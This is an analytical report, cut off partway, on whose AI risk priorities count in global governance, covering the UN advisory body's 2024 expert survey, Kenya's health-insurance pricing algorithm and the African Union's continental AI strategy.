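# Whose AI risk priorities count when global governance consults the Global South

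## What it means for a risk priority to be counted

Most countries import their artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI.

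Governments and international bodies have begun to write rules for AI in United Nations (UN) resolutions, summit declarations and regional strategies. The drafters now routinely invite views from the Global South, a loose name for most countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, but what happens to those views varies widely. A country's priority counts in a weak sense if somebody wrote it down, and in a strong sense if somebody spent money, ran a test or passed a law because of it.

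### Catastrophic risk and deployment harms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes very large, possibly irreversible harm, for example through biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. The worry centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they had tested the models and could not rule out that they would give a novice meaningful help in developing a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues, who describe the episode, add that it remains difficult to judge how much practical obstacles still hold back would-be attackers. The evidence here comes from tests and concerns a possible harm.

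Researchers disagree about how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which respondents see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own over several rounds. Their threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead sets the threshold at about a tenth of humanity being affected. The threshold influences which risks qualify. Using one that includes financial losses, the Delphi experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030, even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities between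 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for the same date.

Deployment harms come from AI systems already in use, and include wrongful exclusion from credit or welfare, surveillance, disinformation and failures in languages that nobody tested. In 2024, for example, Kenya's government began to roll out a machine-learning model that sets what each household pays for public health insurance. A visiting health worker asks what the roof is made of, what kind of toilet the family uses and whether it owns a radio. The model, trained on a 2020 household survey, predicts an income from the answers, and the Social Health Authority charges a percentage of that figure. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes how reporters obtained the details through an access-to-information request, rebuilt the model and found that it overcharges the poorest households and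 undercharges the wealthiest. One Nairobi woman, who had washed clothes for a living until she broke her leg, could not keep up the payments that her further treatment depended on. Nyambura's *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (2026) reports that the authority maintains the model is equitable and protects low-income households. The model is not close to the frontier, and testing it for weapons knowledge would not have caught its fault.

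Some harms, especially disinformation and cyberattacks, are both present and potentially catastrophic. The United Nations panel lists AI-assisted cyberattacks and misleading content among harms that people already suffer, and names cybersecurity and disinformation again among the kinds of misuse that could end in catastrophe. The Delphi survey put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years under present policies at 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks together, and at about 13 per cent for false information. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) note in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* that altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. They argue that widespread disinformation also weakens democratic accountability, which makes it easier for a few people to gather power. An analyst who sorts consultation replies into "present" and "catastrophic"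 can therefore change which group a country falls into by how they classify a single word, such as "disinformation".

Another concern, the AI divide, fits neither family well. It is the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and the ability to build, test and govern AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, against 67 per cent worldwide. The gap also affects countries that adopt AI built elsewhere. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes a case in Tanzania, where the government wanted AI to help decide which roads to repair. The available algorithms had learned from smooth American and European roads, but more than 95 per cent of Tanzania's network is partially paved dirt road, so the government and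 its research partners had to label their own images and train a model from scratch. A ministry in that position may see going without AI as its most pressing risk.

### The term Global South

The American activist Carl Oglesby used the phrase "global south" in a 1969 essay against the Vietnam War. The phrase spread in the 1980s, after the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line between rich and poor countries by income per head. Many people came to associate it with the Group of 77, the coalition through which developing countries bargain at the UN. *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025) traces this history. The term usually covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand.

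The two sociologists also interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics about the term "Global South". Interviewees complained that it lumps together countries with very different politics and technical strength, serves as shorthand for being "behind" in inventing and regulating AI, suggests that people in these countries do not understand technology, and casts them as a market for products from elsewhere. A South African interviewee, quoted in Radiya-Dixit and Christin's policy brief, *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), remarked that China and South Africa both use the label but mean different things by it. Many interviewees still use the term because editors and funders in the United States recognise it. They advise naming the region, country or community wherever possible.

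Replacing "Global South" with "Global Majority" does not settle much, because the authors who prefer the newer term disagree on its meaning. Okolo and Raji apply it to countries. Anthony and colleagues apply it to people, including marginalised communities in Europe and North America, and keep "Global South" for states and institutions. Jilani, in *The Trap of Catchalls*, calls both labels useless, arguing that nobody can address what they cannot describe. That goes too far for diplomacy, where governments do organise and negotiate as the Global South, but it is a fair warning against reading a percentage of "Global South respondents" as a common opinion.

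UN statistics can also mislead, because "non-WEOG" covers more countries than the Global South. The Western European and Others Group (WEOG) is a UN regional group that includes Australia, Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Türkiye and the United States as well as Western European countries. Non-WEOG countries include Japan and Poland.

### Who speaks for a country

Rankings differ within countries as well as between them. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. Development came first almost everywhere. Risks ranked lower, and those mentioned were mostly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, summed up the official mood when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and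 Selvan suggest several reasons. Governments are short of money for health, schools and power. Near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, and deepfakes embarrass politicians personally. Ministers may also fear that strict rules will drive away investors.

Experts answer from their own specialities. In the Delphi survey, each expert rated the severity only of risks in a field they knew, and Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers. Civil society groups often focus on power. The Tech Global Institute asked the UN's dialogue on AI governance to address structural inequalities in who develops and oversees AI, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. The public may simply distrust AI. A 2021 poll by the Lloyd's Register Foundation found that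 this distrust was highest in lower-income countries.

Kenya shows how far apart these voices can be. The government's national strategy names data colonialism, the displacement of workers and the power of platforms as problems to govern, and Iluobe and Selvan place the government among the more safety-minded on the continent. The same government launched the insurance model, whose designers knew that the formula would overestimate the incomes of the poorest and underestimate those of the richest. David Khaoya, who worked on the system early on, told Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, reporters on the investigation, that officials chose to prioritise accuracy for the wealthy. He reasoned that a rich person who pays too little will never complain, while a poor person who pays too much has a motive to appeal. Consultants warned on the eve of the launch that the system was inequitable, and their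 adjustments made its predictions for low-income households only 7 per cent more accurate. Florence Atieno, who was pregnant and struggling to pay, did appeal, and the automated line refused her without giving a reason. An international body that consulted only the ministry responsible for the strategy might have heard a good deal about data colonialism but nothing about insurance premiums.

### Four questions for every consultation

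Asking the same questions of every process helps trace a priority from the person who holds it to a result. Whom did the organisers ask? Which risks could those people name? What stayed in the outcome text? What did anyone then fund, test or enact?

The number of countries represented on a panel does not show how its members are distributed among them. The Delphi panel came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent of its members were from Europe or North America. Language also limits who is consulted. Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed only English speakers for their study of exclusion, and say that this biased their sample.

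The way a question is asked can determine much of the answer. The Delphi experts rated a fixed list of 24 risks. A respondent who mainly feared being shut out of AI would have had to fit that fear under a heading such as "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The rating scale may also fail to capture a risk that is on the list. The organisers included harm to AI systems, but their measure of severity covered only harm to people and institutions, and they warn against reading the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. They suspect that the scale also suited sudden security disasters better than gradual social change.

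An outcome text is the report, declaration, strategy or chairs' summary that a process leaves behind. We check both whether the drafters mentioned a priority and what they did with it. They can move it from the opening to an annex, or replace a request for money with a sentence recognising the issue's importance. The forty members of the UN panel affirm broad agreement with their report but need not endorse every point, so they may not all support a given line equally strongly.

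What happens afterwards, including budgets, laws and the work of AI safety institutes, is the hardest part to trace and the easiest to overlook. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks, and some now use "security" in their names. Iluobe and Selvan caution that national strategies tend to promise more than the state can deliver.

An invented case shows how a risk priority can be included in a declaration and still have no effect. An international agency sends forty governments an open question about AI risks. The island state of Maru consults its nurses and replies that health chatbots give wrong dosage advice in the local language. The agency's declaration includes a sentence on safe performance in all languages. The agency then allocates $10 million for testing, all of it to partner laboratories that already have tests for cyberattack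 and weapons knowledge, all in English. Language tests must wait for voluntary contributions, which never come. Two years later, the chatbots in Maru's clinics still give the same wrong doses.

### Crowding out and its rivals

Saying that the weapons tests took Maru's money is a claim of crowding out, which means that a harm receives less attention, text, money or testing than it would have if catastrophic risk had not been on the agenda. The final budget alone is not real evidence for this claim, because nobody observed what would have happened without the fear of weapons. The agency might have spent the $10 million on languages, or its members might never have given it a testing budget, leaving Maru no better off. A draft budget that gave language tests $2 million, which a committee later moved to the weapons line, would be real evidence.

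A short mention in a text proves even less. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright in their 2025 edition, but narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. Anyone who counted words would find less on bias in the newer edition, though Bengio and colleagues had left the subject to another body. Word counts cannot settle whether this division of labour draws attention away from the omitted harms, which is part of the larger argument over crowding out.

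Two claims compete with the idea that concern about one kind of AI risk crowds out concern about the other. One is that the concerns are complementary, because a country with weak defences against today's harms is also more exposed to larger ones. The other is that the pursuit of access to AI displaces both, because governments in a hurry to catch up put computing power, skills and investment first and leave safety of either kind for later.

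## The UN advisory body and its 2024 survey of experts

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 39 experts whom the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked to propose ways of governing AI internationally. Guterres first suggested such a group in 2020 and announced its members on 26 October 2023. They first met the next day and published an interim report in December. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), appeared on 19 September 2024. It lists the body's meetings by region and gives the results of a survey of experts, so outsiders can compare much of the input the body received with the report it produced.

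The terms of reference allowed for a detailed proposal on a new international agency for AI, but required members to respect existing UN structures and the prerogatives of governments and industry. Donors funded the work outside the regular UN budget. Guterres hinted at the risks he had in mind in the launch press release, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body* (2023). He passed over "a host of doomsday scenarios" and spoke of malicious uses that could undermine trust in institutions, weaken social cohesion and threaten democracy.

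### The members

Governments could nominate candidates, and individuals could answer a public call. Guterres chose from more than 2,000 nominations, according to *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The nominees came from 128 countries, according to the body's 2024 slides, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*.

The 39 members came from 33 countries. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) gives a post and a country for everyone except Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy. By UN regional group, 14 of the other 38 came from the Western European and Others Group, 11 from Asia-Pacific, six from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Excluding the three members from Japan and South Korea, 18 of the 38 came from the Global South, a far larger share than on the Delphi panel.

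Nationality is only a rough guide to where a member's experience lay. James Manyika, listed under Zimbabwe, was a senior vice president at Google. Nazneen Rajani, listed under India, led research at Hugging Face, an American AI company, and Abeba Birhane, listed under Ethiopia, advised the Mozilla Foundation. Others worked in the countries they were listed under, including Philip Thigo, an adviser to Kenya's government, and Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a lecturer at a Senegalese university. Manyika was also one of the Body's four most senior members, and the other three were from WEOG countries. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI, chaired the Body with him, and the two rapporteurs were Ian Bremmer, founder of the American consultancy Eurasia Group, and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch policy specialist at Stanford.

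At least one member, Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was a committed advocate for addressing catastrophic risk. All members served as individuals, and they describe the final text as a majority consensus that no member has to endorse in full.

### The meetings

Most of the outside consultation came after the UN AI Advisory Body's members had framed the subject. Their *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) set out five guiding principles, seven functions for international institutions and a way of sorting risks. It acknowledged that many communities in the Global South had been "largely missing" from discussions of AI governance. From January to May 2024, the members and their staff consulted on the report in more than 50 sessions with over 2,000 people, and received more than 250 written submissions.

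The final report lists 47 outside engagements, each with a regional label, but provides no totals. A count of the rows gives 15 labelled Europe, ten Global, seven North America, six Asia, three Latin America, and two each for Africa, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. Europe and North America therefore account for 22 of the 47, and Africa and Latin America for five.

These labels are based on a meeting's location or host, not on who took part. The members filed a dialogue between the African Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, under Europe. They did the same with a session of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which draws its members from every region. They filed the UN's annual meeting on the status of women under North America. Anyone who uses the tally to measure participation will therefore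 underestimate how often Africans and Latin Americans took part.

Location still matters, because people nearby can attend more easily. The list includes Davos, Silicon Valley, a G7 meeting in Trento and the Mobile World Congress, a trade fair. The two African entries are three days apart in late March, one of them with the African Observatory on Responsible AI. One of the "Europe" entries was a London workshop on 28 February, hosted jointly by the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences), the Body and a British research programme. Wendy Hall, a member of the Body, chaired it, and participants scrutinised four of the seven functions in the interim report. Guests at such a workshop could improve the proposals but had little opportunity to say that the proposals addressed the wrong problem.

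More than 500 experts also joined "deep dives", or sessions on single topics. Peace and security had three sessions, and agriculture and technical standards had two each. Others covered children, gender, health, education, work, the environment and faith groups. Neither loss of control over AI nor the AI divide appears in any session title. Participants may still have raised either subject, for example in the session on open-source AI and the direction of the technology.

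### How the Pulse Check worked

The most direct evidence of which risks people ranked highest comes from the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, a survey that Gill's office ran for the Body from 13 to 25 May 2024. The office received replies from 348 experts in 68 countries, 175 of them WEOG nationals and 173 not. Staff first invited people from their own and the Body's networks, including participants in the deep dives. While the survey was open, they invited more people through referrals from early respondents and through regional networks, especially people from regions that such discussions often neglect.

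Each expert rated 14 areas of harm from 1 ("not concerned") to 5 ("very concerned"). The table below shows the average ratings, starting with the areas that most worried non-WEOG experts. The last column shows how much higher the non-WEOG average is than the WEOG average. Because of rounding, two of these gaps are 0.01 off from the difference between the averages shown.

| Area of harm | WEOG | Non-WEOG | Gap |
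|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 4.03 | 4.20 | +0.17 |
| Inequalities from unequal control and ownership of AI | 4.06 | 4.14 | +0.08 |
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 4.28 | 4.13 | −0.15 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors, such as terrorists | 4.00 | 4.05 | +0.05 |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 3.79 | 3.98 | +0.20 |
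| Inaccurate information in critical fields, such as misdiagnosis | 3.53 | 3.88 | +0.35 |
| Human rights violations | 3.70 | 3.86 | +0.16 |
| State use that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 3.80 | 3.85 | +0.05 |
| Corporate use that harms customers, such as addictive products | 3.54 | 3.83 | +0.29 |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 3.49 | 3.62 | +0.13 |
| Environmental harms | 3.51 | 3.57 | +0.06 |
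| Harms to labour | 3.36 | 3.54 | +0.18 |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 2.95 | 3.28 | +0.34 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 3.04 | 2.98 | −0.06 |

### What the experts feared

WEOG experts and the other experts surveyed agree more than the usual account of a North-South divide would suggest. Both groups rank the same four areas highest, namely armed conflict, unequal control of AI, damage to information integrity, and malicious use by non-state actors. They also rank the same three areas lowest, including loss of control, which is 14th of 14 for WEOG experts and 13th for the others.

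The gap on loss of control is nevertheless among the widest in the survey. Non-WEOG experts scored it 3.28, against 2.95 in WEOG, which runs against the common assumption that runaway AI is a concern of rich countries. Only inaccurate information in critical fields had a wider gap, and only slightly. Non-WEOG experts gave higher scores in general, by about 0.13 points on average across the 14 areas, but that accounts for less than half of the gap on loss of control.

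Chance may account for some of the differences. The answers on loss of control had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, calculated from the published percentages. With that much variation, the averages of two random samples of this size from the same population would differ by more than about 0.27 points only one time in twenty. The gaps on inaccurate information, loss of control and harmful corporate use look too wide for chance to be a likely explanation. The gap on discrimination, at 0.20, could be due to chance for the two groups as a whole. The respondents were not a random sample, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

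The experts were not asked to explain their answers. One possible explanation is that the three wide gaps all concern people who depend on systems that others built and that they cannot repair: the patient with a wrong diagnosis, the customer of an addictive app, and the ministry whose imported software behaves in ways no local engineer can correct. A general fear of AI malfunction fits the numbers less well, because it should also have raised the non-WEOG score for unintended interactions among AI systems, which is slightly lower than the WEOG score.

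The regional averages, which the organisers also published, show how much the label "non-WEOG" hides.

| Region | Experts | Overall concern | Armed conflict | Discrimination | Inaccurate information | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 67 | 4.26 | 4.45 | 4.24 | 4.03 | 3.32 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | 4.07 | 4.43 | 4.17 | 3.71 | 3.33 |
| Eastern Europe | 13 | 4.00 | 3.69 | 3.38 | 3.54 | 2.85 |
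| WEOG | 175 | 3.93 | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.53 | 2.95 |
| Asia-Pacific | 63 | 3.79 | 3.93 | 3.74 | 3.87 | 3.31 |

African and Latin American experts were far more worried about discrimination than WEOG experts, while Asia-Pacific experts were slightly less worried, so the gap between the three regions' combined average and WEOG was a modest 0.20. Concern about human rights violations followed the same pattern, with scores of about 4.1 in Africa and Latin America, 3.70 in WEOG and 3.51 in Asia-Pacific. On loss of control, the three regions had almost identical scores, from 3.31 to 3.33, all above WEOG. The sample of 67 Africans, 63 people from Asia and the Pacific and 30 Latin Americans is too small to be conclusive, but the results don't support the idea that experts from the Global South dismiss the risk of losing control.

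Calling loss of control a Global South priority would be equally wrong on this evidence, because African experts ranked a dozen other concerns above it. They gave their highest score, 4.45, to the use of AI in armed conflict by states.

Gender divided the experts more than region did. Women were more worried than men about all 14 areas. The gender gap was 0.60 points on discrimination, about three times the gap between non-WEOG and WEOG experts, and 0.63 on human rights, about four times the regional gap. The organisers had recruited almost equal shares of women in both regional groups, so gender does not explain the regional gaps. The gender gaps suggest that a regionally balanced panel could still miss much of the disagreement if its members were mostly men.

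### What the survey cannot show

Respondents rated their concern that each harm would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" within the next 18 months. Someone who expected AI to escape human control in 2030 would have had reason to give a low score, as would someone who thought biased credit scoring was already terrible but would not get worse. The scores therefore measure expected worsening up to November 2025, not importance.

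Other risks tend to rank higher when experts look further ahead. Over a five-year horizon, the Delphi experts rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities joint most severe with weapons and cyberattacks. The dangerous-capabilities category includes harm from systems whose goals conflict with those of their users. Saeri and colleagues also found that the experts gave AI misalignment, the pursuit of unintended goals, roughly a 17 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 under present policies. Their panel was far more Western and their question was about severity, so the horizon is only one possible reason for the contrast.

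A UN survey of 1,100 people in 136 countries provides a cleaner comparison because the same people considered several periods. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, respondents named disinformation as the most likely global risk for 2024, AI and other frontier technologies for 2025 to 2031, and a new pandemic for the years after that.

Among Pulse Check respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six expected AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has since devoted its first thematic brief to agents, misalignment and the loss of human control.

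The respondents were also an elite. About three-quarters of both groups reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI, and about half worked in academia. The first invitees came from the organisers' networks, and referrals tend to reach people who know one another. People who deal with AI systems at work, such as nurses and informal traders, did not take part except through experts who spoke for them.

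The organisers assigned people to the non-WEOG group, which includes Japan and Eastern Europe, by nationality. Thirty-eight of the 173 non-WEOG nationals lived in WEOG countries. The organisers counted experts with several nationalities under their country of residence if they were nationals of it, and otherwise under whichever of their nationalities had the fewest respondents. This rule helped to raise the count for regions with fewer respondents in nine cases. Even so, the 72 Americans outnumbered all the Africans.

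The list of 14 areas, like the Delphi list, had no item for being shut out of AI. The Body took up access in a second survey, the Opportunity Scan, in August 2024, which asked about AI's benefits and drew 121 replies from more than 1,000 invitations. Respondents expected AI to contribute less to poorer countries than to richer ones over the next three years. On a five-point scale, they scored its likely effect on economic activity at 2.40 for lower-income countries and 2.96 for higher-income ones, and on scientific discovery at 2.29 and 3.25. Because the organisers covered access in a separate survey, nobody can compare the fear of exclusion with the fear of disinformation on a common scale.

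### Who is at risk, and where

Most lists of AI risks are arranged by type of harm or technical cause. The Body's members thought it futile to attempt a complete list of that kind, because the technology and its uses change too quickly. They proposed starting from vulnerability instead, asking of each risk who could suffer, where, and who should be accountable. The interim report had six headings: individuals, groups, society, the economy, ecosystems, and values and norms. The final version has four: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment.

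The Kenyan insurance model shows how an analysis can change when it starts from who is vulnerable instead of the type of harm. A list by type of harm would put the model under "inaccurate predictions" or "bias", alongside a faulty spam filter. An analyst starting from vulnerability would list poor Kenyan households without a payslip, whose premiums depend on a model that the Social Health Authority chose and must answer for. The resulting policy is also different, because these households need a working appeal more than a general standard of accuracy.

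The members examined one group, children, in detail. They argued that governments should require an assessment of how an AI system affects children, that designers should ask children for their views, and that nobody should use children as subjects in AI experiments. The heading "economy" covered concerns that the Pulse Check left out, including dependence on foreign technology and the "underuse of AI".

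Catastrophic risk fits this scheme badly, because asking who is at risk doesn't help policymakers if everyone is vulnerable. The interim report's paragraph on safety mentioned concern that uncontrollable AI might pose an existential threat, but neither version of the list has an entry for it. Even if the purpose is to make unequal harms visible, a scheme based on vulnerability could have covered disasters short of extinction, where the poorest would often be worse placed. A country with few laboratories and hospitals, for example, is more exposed to an engineered epidemic.

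The members did little to develop the idea themselves. In the interim report they had planned to turn the list into a framework for assessing risk, but by September they had only a revised list, the pages on children and a suggestion that a future UN office should prepare a taxonomy. They based the survey's 14 areas on the list but worded nearly all of them as types of harm or misuse. The question about who might suffer was optional, with a text box for answers, and 188 people gave usable ones. The two most common answers, the Global South (46 people) and marginalised communities (43), are too general to guide a ministry.

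### The 118 countries

The best-known number in the final report is 118, the number of countries that had joined none of the seven international AI agreements or processes the members sampled from outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the first two AI summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

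All 29 WEOG countries took part in at least one initiative. The 118 countries that took part in none were 48 of the 54 in the African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. According to the slides, nine of the 118 ranked among the world's top 60 AI nations, so a lack of AI activity at home does not explain every absence.

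The figure depends on the sample. Most countries cannot join the G7 or the G20, so they were bound to score zero on two of the seven. The members also left out regional agreements and did not count countries that took part only through the African Union or the European Union. They excluded UN texts too, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, which belong to every member state. A different sample would have given a smaller number, though probably the same order of regions. Joining a declaration is also weak evidence of influence over its wording, so the 75 countries that had joined at least one may have had no more say than the rest.

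The members argued from this that underrepresentation leads major initiatives to neglect topics that some regions regard as priorities. Their examples were the governance of training data, access to computing power, the building of AI skills and institutions, discrimination against marginalised groups, and the use of AI in armed conflict. For support they pointed to the differences between WEOG and non-WEOG experts in the Pulse Check. The survey can support only the last two examples, because it had no questions on the others. It also shows a wider gap between the two groups on loss of control than on either of those topics, which the members left out of their examples but mentioned in an annex.

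### What the Body recommended and what followed

The members made seven recommendations: a scientific panel on AI, a twice-yearly policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network of centres to build AI skills, a global fund for AI, a framework for training data, and an AI office inside the UN. The network, the fund and much of the data framework were meant to narrow the AI divide. The case for them was that none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. The members described the fund as a way to "put a floor under the AI divide" through shared computing, data sets and testing tools, but did not promise that it would bring such a cluster to a developing country.

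Catastrophic risk did not crowd out other concerns in this text. The members wrote that they had heard from people who feared extinction, and that they had chosen to focus on near-term opportunities and risks. They declined to recommend an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, although their terms of reference had raised the idea. Some organisations had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth", but the overall feedback was that nobody had yet made the case for such powers. The members named signs that should reopen the question, including the prospect of AI systems that no one can control or contain. They also conceded that if they waited for a threat to emerge, any response could come too late, and suggested that the scientific panel watch for such threats.

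The recommendations were not much stronger on deployment harms. The advisory body discussed disinformation, the top concern in the survey as a whole, and armed conflict, the highest-scoring risk among African and Latin American experts, but neither received a recommendation of its own. The body urged states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which 120 countries already supported, and advised that the new AI office concentrate on civilian uses. The recommendations mostly offered the Global South access to the technology and participation in meetings.

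World leaders took up part of the package within days, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. The Compact committed them to create the scientific panel and the dialogue, and asked Guterres for a proposal on a UN office and for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity. On standards and data, it only called for cooperation. Since then the General Assembly has set up the panel, and governments held the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. UN ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* lists the next one for May 2027, so the dialogue is closer to yearly than twice-yearly. The UN office is UN ODET itself, which succeeded Gill's office and covers digital technology in general.

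The skills network took longer. In July 2026 Guterres announced that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building, as Inter Press Service reported from a conference in China.

The fund does not exist. On *Objective 5.9*, the United Nations web page that tracks this promise in the Compact, officials have marked the only milestone, the submission of a report on financing options, as "Completed". In that report, from July 2025, the United Nations warned that countries without help could become mere consumers of AI designed elsewhere, or suppliers of raw inputs to it. Guterres followed it with another report on the difficulties of developing countries in September 2026. At the 2024 summit where leaders adopted the Compact, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did announce a company fund of $120 million for AI education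 and training around the world.

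## The African Union's Continental AI Strategy

The UN's advisers asked African experts to rate a list of risks that the organisers had drawn up, whereas the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 states, drew up its own. Its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) came out two months before the UN body's final report and shows which risks African officials list when they set the agenda. The officials had some outside help writing it, and the public had little time to influence it.

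### A week to reply

In 2019 the AU's committee on communication and digital technology, meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, asked for a working group to study a common African position on AI. In November 2023 the committee approved a conceptual framework that defined the main elements of a strategy. The AU's Executive Council, where every member state has a seat, then told the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, to speed up work on the full text.

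The Commission sought public input in April 2024. According to the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024), it planned online sessions from 19 to 24 April on four themes: AI's opportunities, its risks, the capabilities Africa needs, and cooperation. For each theme, a moderator would speak for five minutes and three or four panellists for half an hour, leaving an hour for everyone else. People could also fill in an online form on each theme until 25 April.

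Anyone who heard of the consultation at the first session therefore had a week to reply, including the weekend, and about an hour to speak about risks. Officials, researchers and campaigners who already followed AU business could manage that. A farmers' association or trade union that had to ask its branches first would have struggled, and the 60 per cent of Africans who did not use the internet could not take part directly. The UN body, by comparison, consulted for five months. In its account of the consultation, the AU complains that Africans miss global meetings on AI partly because they lack information about them. It gives no figures for attendance or replies, so outsiders cannot trace any risk in the strategy to a member of the public.

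The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is dated May 2024, so replies had five weeks at most to influence it. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, gave the drafters technical and financial support and also influenced the content. The strategy's section on media and information literacy relies on a UNESCO policy brief, and the AU recommends UNESCO's method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems. Most of the other people the AU thanks by name work for AU bodies, regional blocs or UN agencies, or sat on the working group.

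The Executive Council adopted the final text in Accra, Ghana, at its session of 18 and 19 July.

### The AU's ten risks

The AU's section on the main risks has ten entries under four headings, totaling about 350 words in a document of more than 60 pages. The table keeps the AU's order, and the word counts exclude headings and labels.

| AU's heading | Risk | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water for cooling data centres, electronic waste | 56 |
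| System-level | Bias and discrimination | 31 |
| System-level | Privacy and personal data | 48 |
| Structural | Gender equality | 35 |
| Structural | Job displacement | 22 |
| Structural | The AI divide | 35 |
| Structural | Intellectual property | 21 |
| African values | Social cohesion: misinformation, disinformation and hate speech | 10 |
| African values | Democracy and human rights: foreign influence, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance | 43 |
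| African values | Loss of indigenous knowledge and cultural heritage | 49 |

The AU does not present the order as a ranking, and the length of an entry is a poor guide to its importance. Disinformation gets ten words under social cohesion, but it comes up again two lines later under democracy, and information integrity has its own section later in the strategy.

The UN's Pulse Check did not ask about two of the entries, the AI divide and indigenous knowledge. The AU's drafters worried that AI companies would appropriate or misrepresent local knowledge, and that models with too little of it would further marginalize indigenous communities. The worry about foreign influence follows an earlier accusation of spying at the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) describes a 2020 report that accused China of spying on conversations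 there through cameras supplied by the Chinese company Huawei. China denied the accusation.

The list omits armed conflict and unreliable systems. African experts gave armed conflict their highest score in the Pulse Check, but the AU deals with it only in a later section on safety. The AU does mention that applications built in other regions are likely to fit Africa badly, but it lists this among the "inhibitors" to the uptake of AI. A ministry that treats poor fit as an inhibitor will look for ways to get more people using the system, whereas one that treats it as a risk has a reason to test the system first or refuse it.

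The list contains no figures for these harms. The AU does quantify the benefits, though not very carefully. It repeats an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, or 6 per cent of the continent's gross domestic product (GDP). Elsewhere, the strategy puts the combined GDP of Africa's free-trade area at about $3.4 trillion, and $1.5 trillion would be 44 per cent of that. The AU concedes that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking.

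### What changed between May and July

The May draft already listed all ten risks, in the same order and nearly the same words. The AU made larger changes to its proposed responses.

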